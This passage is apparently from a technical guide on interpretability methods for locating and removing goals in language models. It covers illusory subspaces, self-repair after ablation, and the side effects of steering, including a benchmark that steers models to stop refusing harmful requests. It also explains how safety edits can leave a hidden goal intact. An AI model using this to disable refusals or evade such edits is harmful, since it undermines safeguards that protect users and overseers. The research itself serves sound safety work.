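1. Measure the effect of copying the whole state at the same site, either alone or together with one other region of the same layer, whichever context gives the larger effect.
2. Report the learned effect as a multiple of the whole-state effect, and attribute any excess to the training objective.
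3. If the whole state has no clear positive effect, do not treat a learned effect as evidence that the network uses the site.

They would also freeze attention in each case to see how much of the learned effect depends on it. The comparison takes a few runs of the model per pair and no training. It can change how we interpret published rankings. On CausalGym, a benchmark of methods for locating variables, DAS scores about two to three times as high as whole-state copying. Tanyel and Ayvaz rebuilt the benchmark's maps in six models and found that DAS led because it produced a larger effect than whole-state copying at the same places, not because it found better places.

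The comparison measures only the size of an effect, so it cannot establish that the direction is correct. In the three-coordinate network, the illusory direction passes because it has exactly the same effect as the whole state. The direction that Makelov and colleagues consider faithful has a larger effect than the whole residual stream (140.7% against 123.6%). It may well be close to the right direction and still overstate how much the signal normally contributes. A low whole-state effect is also inconclusive, because the network may spread the variable over three or more regions of the sentence, and copying one or two of them would then miss part of its effect.

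### States that the network never reaches

The illusion is one case of a wider problem. An intervention can create a state that no real input would produce. Suppose real states fill a disc of radius 1 centred at the origin. Taking the first coordinate of (1, 0) and the second of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* proves that swapping coordinates will eventually do this for nearly any shape other than a box aligned with the axes. Its experiments cover patching with differences between averages, sparse autoencoder reconstructions and a version of DAS. With all three, the altered states differed from real ones more than samples of real states differed from each other.

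Whether such a departure is harmless depends on the claim. For a claim about behaviour, it is harmless if it changes nothing that later layers use, as with the idle part of a steering vector. It can also be harmless if the patch changes the size of a number but later layers use only its sign. However, a patch that leaves the final answer unchanged may still alter an intermediate layer, which matters to someone studying that layer.

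The same paper gives a worked example of a harmful departure. A small network assigns an input to class A if the outputs of three units sum to more than zero, and to class B otherwise. Each unit outputs zero unless its input is positive. The experimenter subtracts the average class B state from the average class A state and adds the difference to two class B inputs.

| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
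|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A input | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second A input | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Either B input | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B input after the change | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B input after the change | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both altered inputs count as class A, so the intervention succeeds every time. But the first reaches class A only through unit 3, which is inactive on all four real inputs. The paper calls this a hidden pathway. The second uses unit 1, as a real class A input does. A single success rate can therefore combine normal and abnormal routes.

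A hidden pathway can also affect behaviour that nobody tested. In an extension of the example, a third class, C, depends on both unit 3 and a number that varies with the context. When that number is 0, the altered input still counts as class A. When it is 0.8, the altered input becomes class C, although no real input would do so. Similarly, an edit that looks safe on its test prompts could change a model's answers to other prompts.

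One remedy in the paper is to move the altered state back into the region between real class A states. In the example, this turns off unit 3, but the input then no longer counts as class A. That region is not entirely safe either, since the average of the two real class A states also has a total of 0.

The other remedy adds a term to the DAS loss that pulls each patched state towards the average of real states with the same values of the variables. In a language model with 7 billion weights, a small amount of this term made patched states more realistic without lowering interchange accuracy. In artificial tasks, a version of the term that covered only the causal directions also helped the learned directions carry over to new classes. The paper acknowledges that it has no reliable way to tell harmful departures from real states from harmless ones. Limiting the size of a patch would not separate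 the two, because a patch along one direction never moves the state further than copying the whole state does.

### Before using a located subspace for an edit

The three-coordinate network shows what can go wrong when an editor relies on an illusory direction. Suppose that x is a goal the editor wants to remove, and that the editor projects out (1, 1, 0)/√2. The state changes from (x, 0, x) to

(x/2, −x/2, x)

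and the output becomes 0. The edit appears to work, but the third coordinate still holds the goal, and the second now cancels it. This cancellation depends on the first coordinate, which had no role in the original computation. If a new kind of input gives the state (a, 0, x), the output after the edit is x − a. With a = 0 the old behaviour returns in full, and with a = −x it doubles. Projecting out the third coordinate would have removed the behaviour for every value of a.

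Tanyel and Ayvaz raise this possibility for edits made for safety. An edit trained to suppress a behaviour may do so by a route that the network does not use for it, leaving the network's own route in place. They did not test such edits, and their measurements cover neither steering nor ablation. Until someone does, an editor has reason to run several checks on a located subspace:

- Compare its effect with that of the whole state at the same site, on held-out pairs. This exposes the two-coordinate illusion and inflated effects.
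- Repeat the search with the whole-state effect as its target, and compare the result with the difference between averages. A direction that only cross-entropy favours is suspect.
- Where the next computation is a known matrix with many outputs, patch only the part of the direction that it reads, and measure how much real inputs vary along that part.
- Compare patched states with real states that have the same value of the variable, and look for units that are active only after the patch. In the three-coordinate network, patching from 5 into 1 gives (3, 2, 1), while the second coordinate of every real state is 0.
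- Test the patch on inputs that separate the variable from whatever accompanied it in training, which would reveal the dependence on a.

Makelov and colleagues also recommend searching in the residual stream, because everything that earlier layers contribute at a token position has to pass through it. This makes a hidden route around the patch less likely. It doesn't prevent inflation, since the sites Tanyel and Ayvaz mapped were all in the residual stream.

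A detector that only reads activations avoids this failure. A probe along (1, 1, 0)/√2 recovers x from every real state of the three-coordinate network, because the first coordinate equals x and the second is 0. The probe changes nothing, so it cannot activate the dormant coordinate. It still needs validation on new settings, where the first coordinate might not match x, but that requires no patching. Once someone edits the network, the probe may no longer be reliable, because it may receive states unlike those in its validation data. After the edit above, for example, it reads 0 on every input, even though the third coordinate still holds x.

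## Checking that a removed drive stays removed

A drive is a component whose output pushes the model towards a behaviour. Even when an editor ablates the right drive, the behaviour may persist because other parts of the network can also produce it. It may continue as before, weaken a little, or stop on the test prompts but return on others, depending on what the rest of the network does.

### Copies, backups and opponents

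Suppose component A writes a = 1 whenever some trigger appears, and the network's output measures how strongly the behaviour shows. The table compares the earlier network, which has a backup, with two others, one with a copy and one with an opponent. Removing a component means setting its output to 0.

| Other component | Output | Nothing removed | A removed | Only the other removed | Both removed |
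|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A copy, c = 1 | the larger of a and c | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A backup, b = 1 − a | a + b | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| An opponent, n = −0.7a | a + n | 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The copy behaves the same whether or not A is present. A contributes 1, but removing it lowers the output by only 0.3 because the opponent cancels most of what A writes.

Removing both components stops the behaviour in every case. But removing the opponent while leaving A intact more than triples the behaviour, from 0.3 to 1. If A is only half removed (a = 0.5), removing the opponent raises the output from 0.15 to 0.5. Deleting every component that reacts to an ablation is therefore unsafe.

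### Direct and total effect

The direct and total effects of a removal, which already differed in the backup network, help distinguish these cases. Let Y be the output, Z the component's output, and z′ the value that replaces Z.

total effect = Y under do(Z := z′) − Y without the change

direct effect = Y under do(Z := z′), with all other components held at their original outputs − Y without the change

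Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the gap between them:

self-repair = total effect − direct effect

For example, if an attention head adds 0.5 to the score of the correct next word, and removing the head lowers that score by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

In the network with the backup, removing A has a direct effect of −1 and a total effect of 0, so the self-repair is 1. With the opponent, the direct effect is −1 and the total effect is −0.3, so the self-repair is 0.7 even though the behaviour has stopped completely. With the copy, the behaviour survives completely, but both effects and the self-repair are 0. Comparing the two effects can therefore reveal backups and opponents, but it misses copies of this kind.

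In a transformer, researchers can estimate a component's direct effect without ablating anything. An output matrix turns the final residual stream into a logit, or raw score, for each possible next token. The stream is a sum of component outputs, so multiplying one component's output by the matrix row for a token gives that component's direct contribution to the token's logit, if the final rescaling of the stream is held fixed.

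### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Researchers first noticed self-repair in GPT-2 Small, on the task of choosing the name that appears only once in a sentence. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) identified 26 attention heads that account for most of the model's performance on this task. Three of these, the name movers, attend to the right name and copy it to the output.

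Wang and colleagues ablated a head by replacing its output with its average over sentences that had the same grammar but three unrelated names. This removes the information about which name occurs twice but keeps the fact that a name should come next. When they ablated the name movers, other heads, which they called backup name movers, began moving the name. Two further heads, the negative name movers, lower the score of the correct name in the intact model. Wang and colleagues warn that an ablated model can show a different structure from the intact one, which complicates any search for a complete mechanism.

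They suspected that the self-repair came from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one part. But McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found self-repair in a 7-billion-weight version of the language model Chinchilla that was trained without dropout. Dropout is therefore not necessary for self-repair, though it may still have contributed in GPT-2.

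Their experiment used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as the sport a particular athlete plays. They ablated one layer at a time by replacing its output with its output on other prompts, then measured the logit of the word the intact model had ranked highest. In one example, ablating the attention part of layer 18 increased the direct effect of attention in layer 20. They named this after the Hydra, the mythical monster that grows new heads when someone cuts one off. Late MLP layers behaved more like the opponent in the table, because they normally lowered the top word's logit and lowered it less after the ablation.

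In the middle layers, these two responses restored about 70% of the lost logit. The compensation was most predictable at layer 23 of 32, where it explained 92% of the variance in how later layers changed. Almost all of the compensation at that layer came from MLPs reducing the logit less than before, so a large response to an ablation need not mean that another component has taken over the removed one's role.

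### How much of the repair is rescaling

Both studies used narrow sets of prompts. Rushing and Nanda instead ablated single heads on ordinary text, in several families of models. For each head, they focused on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. For many heads in the later layers, the rest of the network compensated for the ablation (self-repair), but usually only in part, and the amount varied greatly from token to token. For the same head, the network might restore almost nothing on one token and more than the whole loss on another, so that the model did better there without the head.

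Part of this repair came from no attention head or MLP at all. Before the output matrix, a transformer divides the residual stream by a number S proportional to the stream's size, a step called LayerNorm in many models. Removing a head's output usually makes the stream smaller, so the division leaves everything else larger. If S′ is the value after the ablation and no other component responds,

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect

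Suppose the original logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. Rescaling adds 0.02 × 15 = 0.3, and removing the head subtracts 1.02 × 0.5 = 0.51. The logit therefore falls by only 0.21, less than half of the head's direct effect, even though no other component has taken over the head's function.

Across many layers, LayerNorm made up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. Rushing and Nanda capped each token's percentage between 0 and 100 before averaging, and they treat the result as a rough indication. They also report that LayerNorm explains up to about 30% of self-repair, which is a different quantity. The results also depend on the kind of ablation. For one head in a small Pythia model, S shrank on 91% of tokens when the replacement came from unrelated text, on 99% when it was the head's average, and on all tokens when it was zero. For another head,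 zero ablation sometimes raised the correct word's logit even though the head had been supporting that word.

In the final MLP layer, a few neurons often accounted for much of the remaining repair. In Llama 7B, the neuron that contributed most made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But the important neurons changed with the prompt. For one head in a Pythia model, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors on more than 16% of the tokens examined. A list of compensating neurons compiled from one set of prompts will therefore miss many that matter on others.

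Rushing and Nanda offer a tentative explanation for backup heads. Several heads may be able to do the same job when a signal shows it is needed, and the earliest head to detect that signal may also mark the job as done. If that head is removed, the job isn't marked as done, so a later head does it. Rushing and Nanda tested this by copying the state that the name movers read into the place where the backup heads read, and the backup heads began to move names, which supports the explanation. However, some common kinds of head seem to have no backups, which counts against it. If the explanation is right for a given behaviour, an editor would do better to remove the signal that triggers the behaviour than the heads that carry it out.

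### Ablation as a dose

Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair has a single mechanism. In October 2026, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu argued in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that it does. They say components that seem to switch on after an ablation follow the same rule before and after it. Deleting a component tests that rule at only one point. The backup in the table, *b* = 1 − *a*, writes 0.5 when *a* falls to 0.5, whereas a switch that turns on only when A fails completely would still write 0. An experimenter has to reduce *a* gradually to tell them apart.

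Ahmad and colleagues did this while language models judged statements true or false. Each true statement had a false counterpart that differed only in the fact it asserted. Let a be an activation on one input, a′ its value on the counterpart, and m the midpoint between them. Replacing a with v is then a dose of

λ = 2(v − m)/(a − a′)

A dose of 1 leaves the activation unchanged, 0 sets it halfway between its values on the two inputs, and −1 replaces it with its value on the counterpart. The table shows the results for an activation of 3 on the input and 1 on the counterpart, so m = 2.

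| New activation | Dose on the input | Dose on the counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 0 | −2 | 2 |

Here, zero ablation changes the signal instead of removing it. It is a dose of −2 on the input, which goes beyond a full swap to the counterpart, and a dose of 2 on the counterpart, which strengthens the signal already there. Projecting out a direction has the same drawback because it sets the reading along that direction to zero, regardless of the normal range. LEACE largely avoids this by moving both classes to a common average.

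Other ablations also give uneven doses. With equal numbers of true and false statements, replacing an activation with its average gives a dose of about 0 overall, but the dose can be large on pairs whose activations barely differ. It reached a size of 5.1 in these experiments. Replacing the activation with its value on a random statement gives a dose near 1 or −1, which either leaves the signal alone or reverses it.

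In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the margin, meaning the logits for the right verdict minus those for the wrong one. The experimenters gave these core neurons a range of doses. At each dose they measured the contribution E of directions in later layers, which is how far the margin fell when they swapped one direction's activation for its value on the counterpart. They applied matching doses to both statements, so the two core activations stayed equally far from the midpoint on opposite sides. For doses between −1 and 1, they describe the results by

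E(λ) = own + γλ

where "own" is the direction's contribution when the core's signal is gone, and γ measures how much the contribution depends on that signal. If γ is negative, the contribution rises as the core's signal falls, and they call the direction a counterweight. If γ is positive, they call it a relay.

One neuron in Mistral had own = 0.095 and γ = −0.093. According to the fitted line, two influences nearly cancel each other in the intact model, leaving a contribution of 0.002. The dose removes one of them, the core's signal, and the contribution rises to 0.095. Someone who compared only these two conditions might conclude instead that a dormant backup had switched on.

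The experiment used directions whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth. Across versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the core could affect 81 of these directions, and 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of those 68, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. A nonzero slope does not show that the response followed a straight line. Lines fitted at doses of −1, 0 and 1 explained 65 to 91% of the variance at doses of −½ and ½, depending on the model, and adding a quadratic term cut the squared error to about a sixth. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the response is gradual, but weaker evidence that it is exactly linear.

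They also tested the heads of GPT-2 Small by giving doses to two of the name movers. Seven of the ten heads in later layers followed the law, all with negative slopes, and five of the seven were backup name movers. Two other backup name movers had no measurable slope. Ahmad and colleagues accept that some component may have no link to the core in normal use and respond only after an ablation, so they have not ruled out true backups.

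They found that rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the change in contribution for the three neurons they checked, much less than 30%. The two figures are not comparable, though, because theirs measures changes in single neurons, whereas the 30% refers to a head's direct effect. Theirs also comes from swapping activations, which does not necessarily shrink the residual stream, and they say that experiments with deletions still have to control for rescaling.

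The true/false task also limits the result because it has only two classes and one answer position, and the directions tested all had recognizable links to words about truth. A goal may have many alternatives, and with more than two classes, the same ablation can be a different dose for each component that reads the altered state. An editor could then no longer describe the ablation with one number.

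### What a weak ablation leaves open

If ablating a component changes nothing, the component may be idle, or it may have a copy or a backup. McGrath and colleagues suggest that more important components may be more likely to withstand ablation. A large direct effect combined with a small total effect is evidence of compensation. If both effects are small, only removing several components together can distinguish an idle component from one of several copies.

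A partial effect is just as easy to misread. If an ablation cuts a behaviour by 30%, the component did not necessarily produce 30% of it. In the network with the opponent, A produces all of the behaviour, but removing A lowers the output by much less than the amount A writes. A partial effect can also be an average over inputs, where the removal works completely on half of them and not at all on the rest.

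The true/false experiment shows how compensation affects these percentages. Swapping the core neurons to their counterparts' values removed 53 to 57% of the margin, and on average the models still favoured the right verdict. Some of the surviving margin appeared only after the swap, as other components compensated. In Gemma, a single counterweight restored 17% of what the swap had erased on true statements and 25% on false ones. A larger dose would not have removed the margin more cleanly, because doses beyond a full swap eventually made the models favour the wrong verdict.

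### Tests before relying on a removal

These experiments tested names, facts and the prediction of ordinary text, so applying them to goals is an inference. It is reasonable to expect rescaling to affect goals too, because it affects whatever a transformer writes to its residual stream. Backups are less certain, because a goal may depend on different machinery and act over many steps. There are some signs of the same difficulty in work closer to goals, where a misaligned persona was only partly removed from a language model and a maze agent had redundant goal channels. Anyone editing a goal therefore has good reason to check for compensation, but no good estimate of how much to expect.

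One check is to remove components jointly:

1. Ablate the drive and record which other components now contribute more to the behaviour.
2. Keep only those that support the behaviour after the ablation, and leave out those that still oppose it.
3. Ablate the drive and these components together, and compare the result with ablating the drive and an equal number of random components.
4. Repeat until the behaviour stops or no new supporter appears.

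In the models with two core neurons, dosing both neurons had a larger effect on later directions than dosing either one alone. At low doses, the joint effect exceeded the sum of the separate effects. Testing components one at a time can therefore underestimate what they do together. But the procedure may miss copies, whose contributions don't change when the drive disappears. Testing every pair is possible in GPT-2 Small, where 144 heads make 10,296 pairs, but the number of combinations grows quickly with model and group size. Removing a signal that all the copies depend on would avoid this search, if the editor can find one.

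The final test should measure the total effect of the removal. Rushing and Nanda recommend freezing LayerNorm or avoiding zero ablation to find out what a head does, but LayerNorm needs to work normally when testing a removal. The test should also cover whole responses and complete tasks, because the main measurements in these studies cover one token at a time and can't show whether a behaviour returns a paragraph later.

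Testing on new inputs matters because both the drive and its backups may depend on the prompt. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) notes that little earlier work had tested circuits outside the prompt format used to find them. It tests the GPT-2 Small circuit on prompt variants that can repeat both names, where the rule "choose the name that isn't repeated" no longer gives an answer. Equivalent tests for a removed goal would use new tasks, new triggers and situations in which the old goal conflicts with instructions. Even if the goal doesn't recur in 300 varied tests, its recurrence rate could still be about 1%, by the same calculation as for a probe's false alarms.

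Further training can bring a behaviour back without restoring the component that someone removed. Suppose the behaviour's strength is y = (w₁ + w₂)x, with w₁ = 0.8 and w₂ = 0.2. An editor sets w₁ to 0 and keeps it there, which cuts the behaviour by 80%. If later training rewards y = x, gradient descent will raise w₂ towards 1. The behaviour then returns in full while w₁ is still 0, so inspecting w₁ would not detect the change.

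The amount of compensation can also change with training. Ahmad and colleagues found counterweights in the same places before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In Mistral, however, the counterweights restored 24 to 25% of the erased margin before that training and 8 to 11% after it. An editor who measured compensation only in the text predictor would have the wrong figure for the assistant.

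A more demanding check is to train the edited model on examples of the old behaviour and count how many it needs before the behaviour returns. The count is hard to interpret without a comparison model that never had the behaviour, because that model could also learn it from the examples. If the edited model needs far fewer examples than the comparison model, the edit probably left part of the old mechanism in place.

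## Measuring what else an edit changes

Setting all of a model's activations to zero would permanently remove any goal, along with everything else the model can do. Besides showing that an edit lasts, an editor therefore has to show that it is specific, meaning it changed its target and left the rest of the model unchanged.

### What an edit should leave alone

Editing a goal should change some behaviour. If an editor removes the organism's loyalty to Bird Labs, its advice about which hardware to buy should change, but its explanations of how hardware works should not. Before testing, the editor needs to decide which behaviours should change, because afterwards almost any change can be explained as part of the goal.

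The table lists what should normally stay the same. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) use most of these tests in *SteeringSafety*, a benchmark for the side effects of steering. Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) measured coherence in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* by having a language model rate the grammar, consistency and relevance of each answer. The truth-probe study counted any "True" or "False" as coherent, so its check would miss most damage to coherence.

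| What should stay the same | How to test it |
|---|---|
| Abilities | Accuracy on science questions, mathematics problems and questions about long documents |
| Factual beliefs | Choosing between true statements and common misconceptions, and answering encyclopedia questions |
| Other goals and values | Favouring one company's products, prolonging conversations, flattering users, and answers to moral and political questions |
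| Refusals | The share of harmful requests that the model refuses, and the share of harmless but alarming-looking requests that it answers |
| Coherence | Ratings of the text, and how improbable the text is according to another language model |

None of these tests measures a goal directly. A model that prolongs conversations may have a goal of keeping users engaged, or it may only have a chatty style. A proper test of the model's other goals would put it in situations where it has to act on them.

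A detector's false alarm rate only has to be low enough for people to handle the flags, because the detector doesn't change the network's computation. But an edit changes the computation on every input it acts on, even when the goal plays no part. An ungated edit that spoils 2% of 9,900 honest conversations would spoil 198 of them, and nobody would receive an alert.

### Effectiveness and entanglement

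Siu and colleagues summarize an edit with two numbers. Let y be a model's score on a dataset before the edit, between 0 and 1, and let y′ be its score afterwards. Then

effectiveness = the average of (y′ − y) / (1 − y) over the target datasets

entanglement = √(the average of (y′ − y)² over all other datasets)

Effectiveness is the share of the possible improvement that the edit achieved. Raising a score from 0.80 to 0.90 closes half of the gap to 1, so it counts as 0.5. Entanglement uses the raw changes, because dividing them by the remaining gap would make a one-point change from 99% count as much as a change from 0 to 100%.

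Suppose an edit changes three other scores by −0.10, +0.02 and 0. The squares are 0.01, 0.0004 and 0, so

entanglement = √(0.0104 / 3) ≈ 0.059

The plain average of the changes is −0.027, because the gain offsets part of the loss. Squaring the changes prevents this offsetting and gives large changes more weight. It also discards their signs, so Siu and colleagues split the square of entanglement into harmful and beneficial parts. Here the harmful share is 0.01 / 0.0104, or about 96%.

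Harmful and beneficial side effects both count against a claim that an edit is specific, since even an unplanned improvement shows that the edit affected more than its target. The harmful effects matter more for decisions about safety.

### What the benchmark found

Siu and colleagues steered each of three language models (Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B) to stop refusing harmful requests, to make fewer false or unsupported claims, or to show less social bias. Removing refusals shows what else changes when someone disables a safeguard, though it is not a safety improvement.

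The researchers compared five methods. DIM takes the difference between the average activations of two groups of examples and sets the component of the model's activations along that direction to zero. ACE instead sets that component to its average on the negative examples. CAA adds the difference between the averages to the activations. PCA adds the direction along which the example activations vary most, and LAT adds the direction along which differences between random pairs of them vary most. For each method, they discarded any combination of layer and strength that changed the model's next-word probabilities too much on ordinary instructions, then chose the one that worked best on validation data.

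No method was best in every case. DIM and ACE closed more than half of the gap in removing refusals in Llama and Qwen. Every method closed less than 20% of the gap for bias, and results for false claims varied widely between models. The table gives some of the side effects, averaged over models and methods.

| What the edit targeted | What else changed | Entanglement, in points | Harmful share |
|---|---|---|---|
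| Refusals | Social behaviour, such as flattery | 12.9 | 99% |
| Refusals | Moral judgment | 9.7 | 92% |
| Refusals | Misconceptions and distorted paraphrases | 6.6 | 30% |
| Refusals | Reasoning | 0.9 | 93% |
| False claims | Moral judgment | 6.9 | 90% |
| False claims | Social behaviour | 4.2 | 62% |
| Bias | False claims | 2.2 | 52% |

Harmful changes made up 84.3% of squared entanglement across all 990 side effects. By count, 515 side effects were harmful, 343 were beneficial and 132 were zero, so harmful changes were more common and also tended to be larger. The 84.3% figure excludes political views, for which neither direction counts as harm. Steering against false claims moved those views by as much as 25% to the right in one case and 28% to the left in another.

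The worst single result was a 76% deterioration in a social behaviour. Measurements of social behaviour are also the least certain. Each test has only about 110 prompts, and the language model's judgements matched human ratings less closely than they did in the tests for refusals and false claims, which used other judges. Siu and colleagues treat these scores as showing trends. They also cut answers off after 64 tokens, so the benchmark would miss damage that appears later in a response.

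Two edits with the same target can have opposite side effects. In Llama, both PCA and CAA reduced claims with no basis in the model's training data. PCA also reduced claims that contradicted a supplied text, but CAA increased them. A side-effect measurement therefore applies only to the edit tested.

### A map of side effects

Siu and colleagues steered a few behaviours and measured many. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) tried to steer each of 67 behaviours in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B, and measured the effect on all the others. The behaviours range from giving concise answers to recognizing harmful intent. The experiment for each behaviour had four steps.

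1. Find the range of strengths that leaves the text intact.
2. Steer at five strengths in that range, with four answers to each of 96 prompts at each strength.
3. Have another language model score every answer on all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4.
4. Fit a line to each behaviour's score as the strength rises, and multiply its slope by the width of the range.

The results form a cross-effect matrix, where the entry in row i and column j is the effect of steering behaviour i on behaviour j. Rows count only if steering reliably changed the intended behaviour, which left 52, 52 and 47 rows in the three models.

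Between 33 and 50% of the tested pairs showed a statistically significant side effect, or about 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on the four-point scale. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards clearer explanations of policy raised the score for initiative by 1.09 points. The experiment could typically detect effects of about 0.1 points or more, so the remaining pairs may have smaller effects.

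One pattern accounts for about 64% of the variance in the matrix. Steering that makes answers more elaborate raises scores for initiative, depth of explanation and step-by-step help together, and steering towards short answers lowers all three. Answer length alone explains at most 19% of the effects. Someone editing a model could easily mistake this general shift for a specific change of goal, because a wordier model shows more signs of almost any helpful trait.

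How two behaviours affect each other often depends on which one the experimenter steers. Among pairs where steering each behaviour significantly changed the other, the two effects had opposite signs in 18 to 26% of cases. For example, steering Gemma-3-4B towards thoroughness made it disclose uncertainty more, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

This asymmetry undermines the common shortcut of checking whether two steering directions are similar. The cosine between directions A and B is the same as that between B and A, so it can't predict opposite effects. Cosines explained at most 19% of the variance in the matrix, and the best adjusted version explained 23%. A low cosine with the refusal direction also doesn't show that an edit will leave refusals unchanged. In three versions of the test on Gemma-3-4B, each using 26 steered behaviours or fewer, cosines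 with that direction correlated with the measured effects on refusal at only 0.01, 0.24 and 0.05.

The scores depend on the model that assigned them. A second model largely agreed with its rankings, but agreement with a human rater (one of the researchers) met the preset standard for only four of 15 important behaviours. The matrix is good evidence that side effects are common and asymmetric, but the size of any one entry is less certain.

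### Forecasting where to look

Measuring a full matrix took about 128,000 answers per model, so Ong and colleagues looked for a way to predict side effects without steering. They trained a probe for each behaviour on activations from ordinary, unsteered answers. On the same answers, they fitted a matrix W that predicts the activation four or five layers later from the activation at the steering layer. If vᵢ is the steering direction for behaviour i and rⱼ is the probe for behaviour j, the forecast is

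effect of i on j ∝ (Wvᵢ)·rⱼ

This can predict opposite effects. For example, suppose the directions for A and B are (1, 0) and (0, 1), their probes are the same two vectors, and W maps (1, 0) to (1, −0.5) and (0, 1) to (0.5, 1). Steering A then lowers B by 0.5, while steering B raises A by 0.5. The cosine between the directions is 0, which suggests no effect either way.

The real forecasts were useful but rough. For the 10% of side effects it predicted to be largest, the method got the direction right 68 to 78% of the time, compared with 50 to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. The rank correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.27 to 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for plain cosines. These results cover only the 37 to 46 behaviours in each model that probes could read well.

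The method was worse at predicting which effects would be largest. Knowing how much each behaviour usually moves when someone steers something else worked better, but that requires earlier steering experiments. A forecast can help an editor decide what to test first, but it can't replace testing, because even the most confident predictions got the direction wrong in at least a fifth of cases.

### Choosing a less disruptive edit

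Many different changes to an activation can produce the same reading along a target direction. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, propose choosing the one that disturbs everything else least. Their method, COAST, works with activations scaled to length 1. Given an activation h and a target direction d, it looks for a new activation x such that

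x·d = α and |x| = 1

where α is the desired reading. Among all such x, it minimizes

cost = the average of (r·(x − h))² over reference activations r

The reference activations come from ordinary text. COAST penalizes a change more if it lies along directions in which these activations are usually large. It starts from the nearest x that meets both conditions, then reduces the penalty step by step while keeping the length and target reading fixed.

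Suppose d = (1, 0, 0), h = (0, 0.8, 0.6) and α = 0.6. A change in the second coordinate carries nine times the penalty of an equal change in either of the others, and the total penalty is the sum over the three coordinates. Slerp, which rotates h straight towards d, gives (0.6, 0.64, 0.48), while COAST gives about (0.6, 0.73, 0.33). Both reach the target reading of 0.6, but COAST changes the second coordinate less and the third more. This reduces the penalty for changes outside the target from about 0.24 to about 0.12.

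The researchers compared methods by how often steering produced the target behaviour and how well the models then did on six short tests of ability. Simply adding a steering vector did badly. In Gemma-2-9B, a success rate of 30 to 40% came with a 10 to 20% drop in performance. The small effects on reasoning reported in SteeringSafety therefore don't show that steering leaves abilities unharmed, especially since that study's filter had removed the most disruptive settings.

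At the same success rate, COAST was up to 20% more accurate than plain addition. But averaged over a range of strengths, its accuracy was close to Slerp's: 65.70% versus 65.95% in one Llama model, and 72.17% versus 71.88% in Gemma. Each test had only 100 questions, so differences this small could be noise. Most of the advantage over plain addition probably comes from rotating the activation without changing its length, which Slerp also does.

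Nguyen and colleagues also report a correlation stronger than −0.9 between their cost metric and accuracy in Qwen2.5-14B. Their data points come from plain addition and COAST at various strengths, and stronger steering can both raise the cost and lower accuracy. The correlation is therefore weak evidence that the cost can be used to identify the less harmful of two equally strong edits.

### Conditional steering and weight edits

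Siu and colleagues tested how far a gate reduces side effects by comparing three versions of each edit: one with the filter for ordinary instructions, one without it, and one with a gate in its place. Removing the filter often more than doubled entanglement when the edit targeted refusals or false claims. For refusals, the gated edits were as effective as the unfiltered ones, and their entanglement was close to that of the filtered ones.

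The gate worked less well for bias, because questions about bias resemble the ordinary instructions that the researchers used to calibrate it, so it opened too often. A gate can also do well in calibration and still let side effects through. In Llama, the gate for two of the methods against false claims had an F1 score of 0.90 out of 1. F1 combines the share of target prompts that open the gate with the share of openings that are correct. Yet gated steering against false claims that contradict a supplied text made Llama more willing to comply with harmful requests, much more biased and worse at moral judgment. The F1 score measures how well the gate separates target prompts from ordinary instructions, so it may be a poor guide to whether the gate stays closed on a moral dilemma.

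Conditional steering gives up some reliability for specificity, because it does nothing when its gate wrongly stays closed and it depends on software that someone can switch off. A weight edit avoids both problems, but nobody can reduce its strength for a sensitive conversation.

SteeringSafety did not test weight edits. Of the methods it tested, DIM is the closest to a weight edit, because an editor could project the same direction out of the weights, with similar side effects. Further training changes many more computations than steering does, so steering results do not reliably predict the side effects of further training.

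### Controls for a claim of specificity

A short list of unchanged test scores is weak evidence that an edit is specific. The edit may have been too small to change anything, or the tests may have missed what it changed. Five controls address these possibilities.

- Apply random directions of equal size. If they cause the same side effects, the model is simply sensitive to disturbance. Ong and colleagues found that random directions moved scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength, but they checked just six combinations. Random directions may also miss everything the model uses, so directions for unrelated behaviours make a harder comparison.
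- Compare edits that have the same effect on the target. An edit that does almost nothing will always look specific. LAT had some of the best ratios of effectiveness to entanglement for bias, although its effectiveness was low.
- Measure target and side effects at several strengths, which gives a dose curve for each.
- Keep some behaviours out of the tuning. An editor who picks a layer because it left ten test scores unchanged needs other tests to find out whether the edit is specific.
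- Test rare and high-stakes inputs separately, with enough examples of each kind.

The number α in a steering formula means different things in different methods, so Bhalla and colleagues compared methods by how far each one moved the activations. Matching by distance is right when comparing an edit with a random direction. But when two edits move the activations equally far, one may change the target twice as much. A fair comparison of their side effects would then use the weaker edit at a higher strength.

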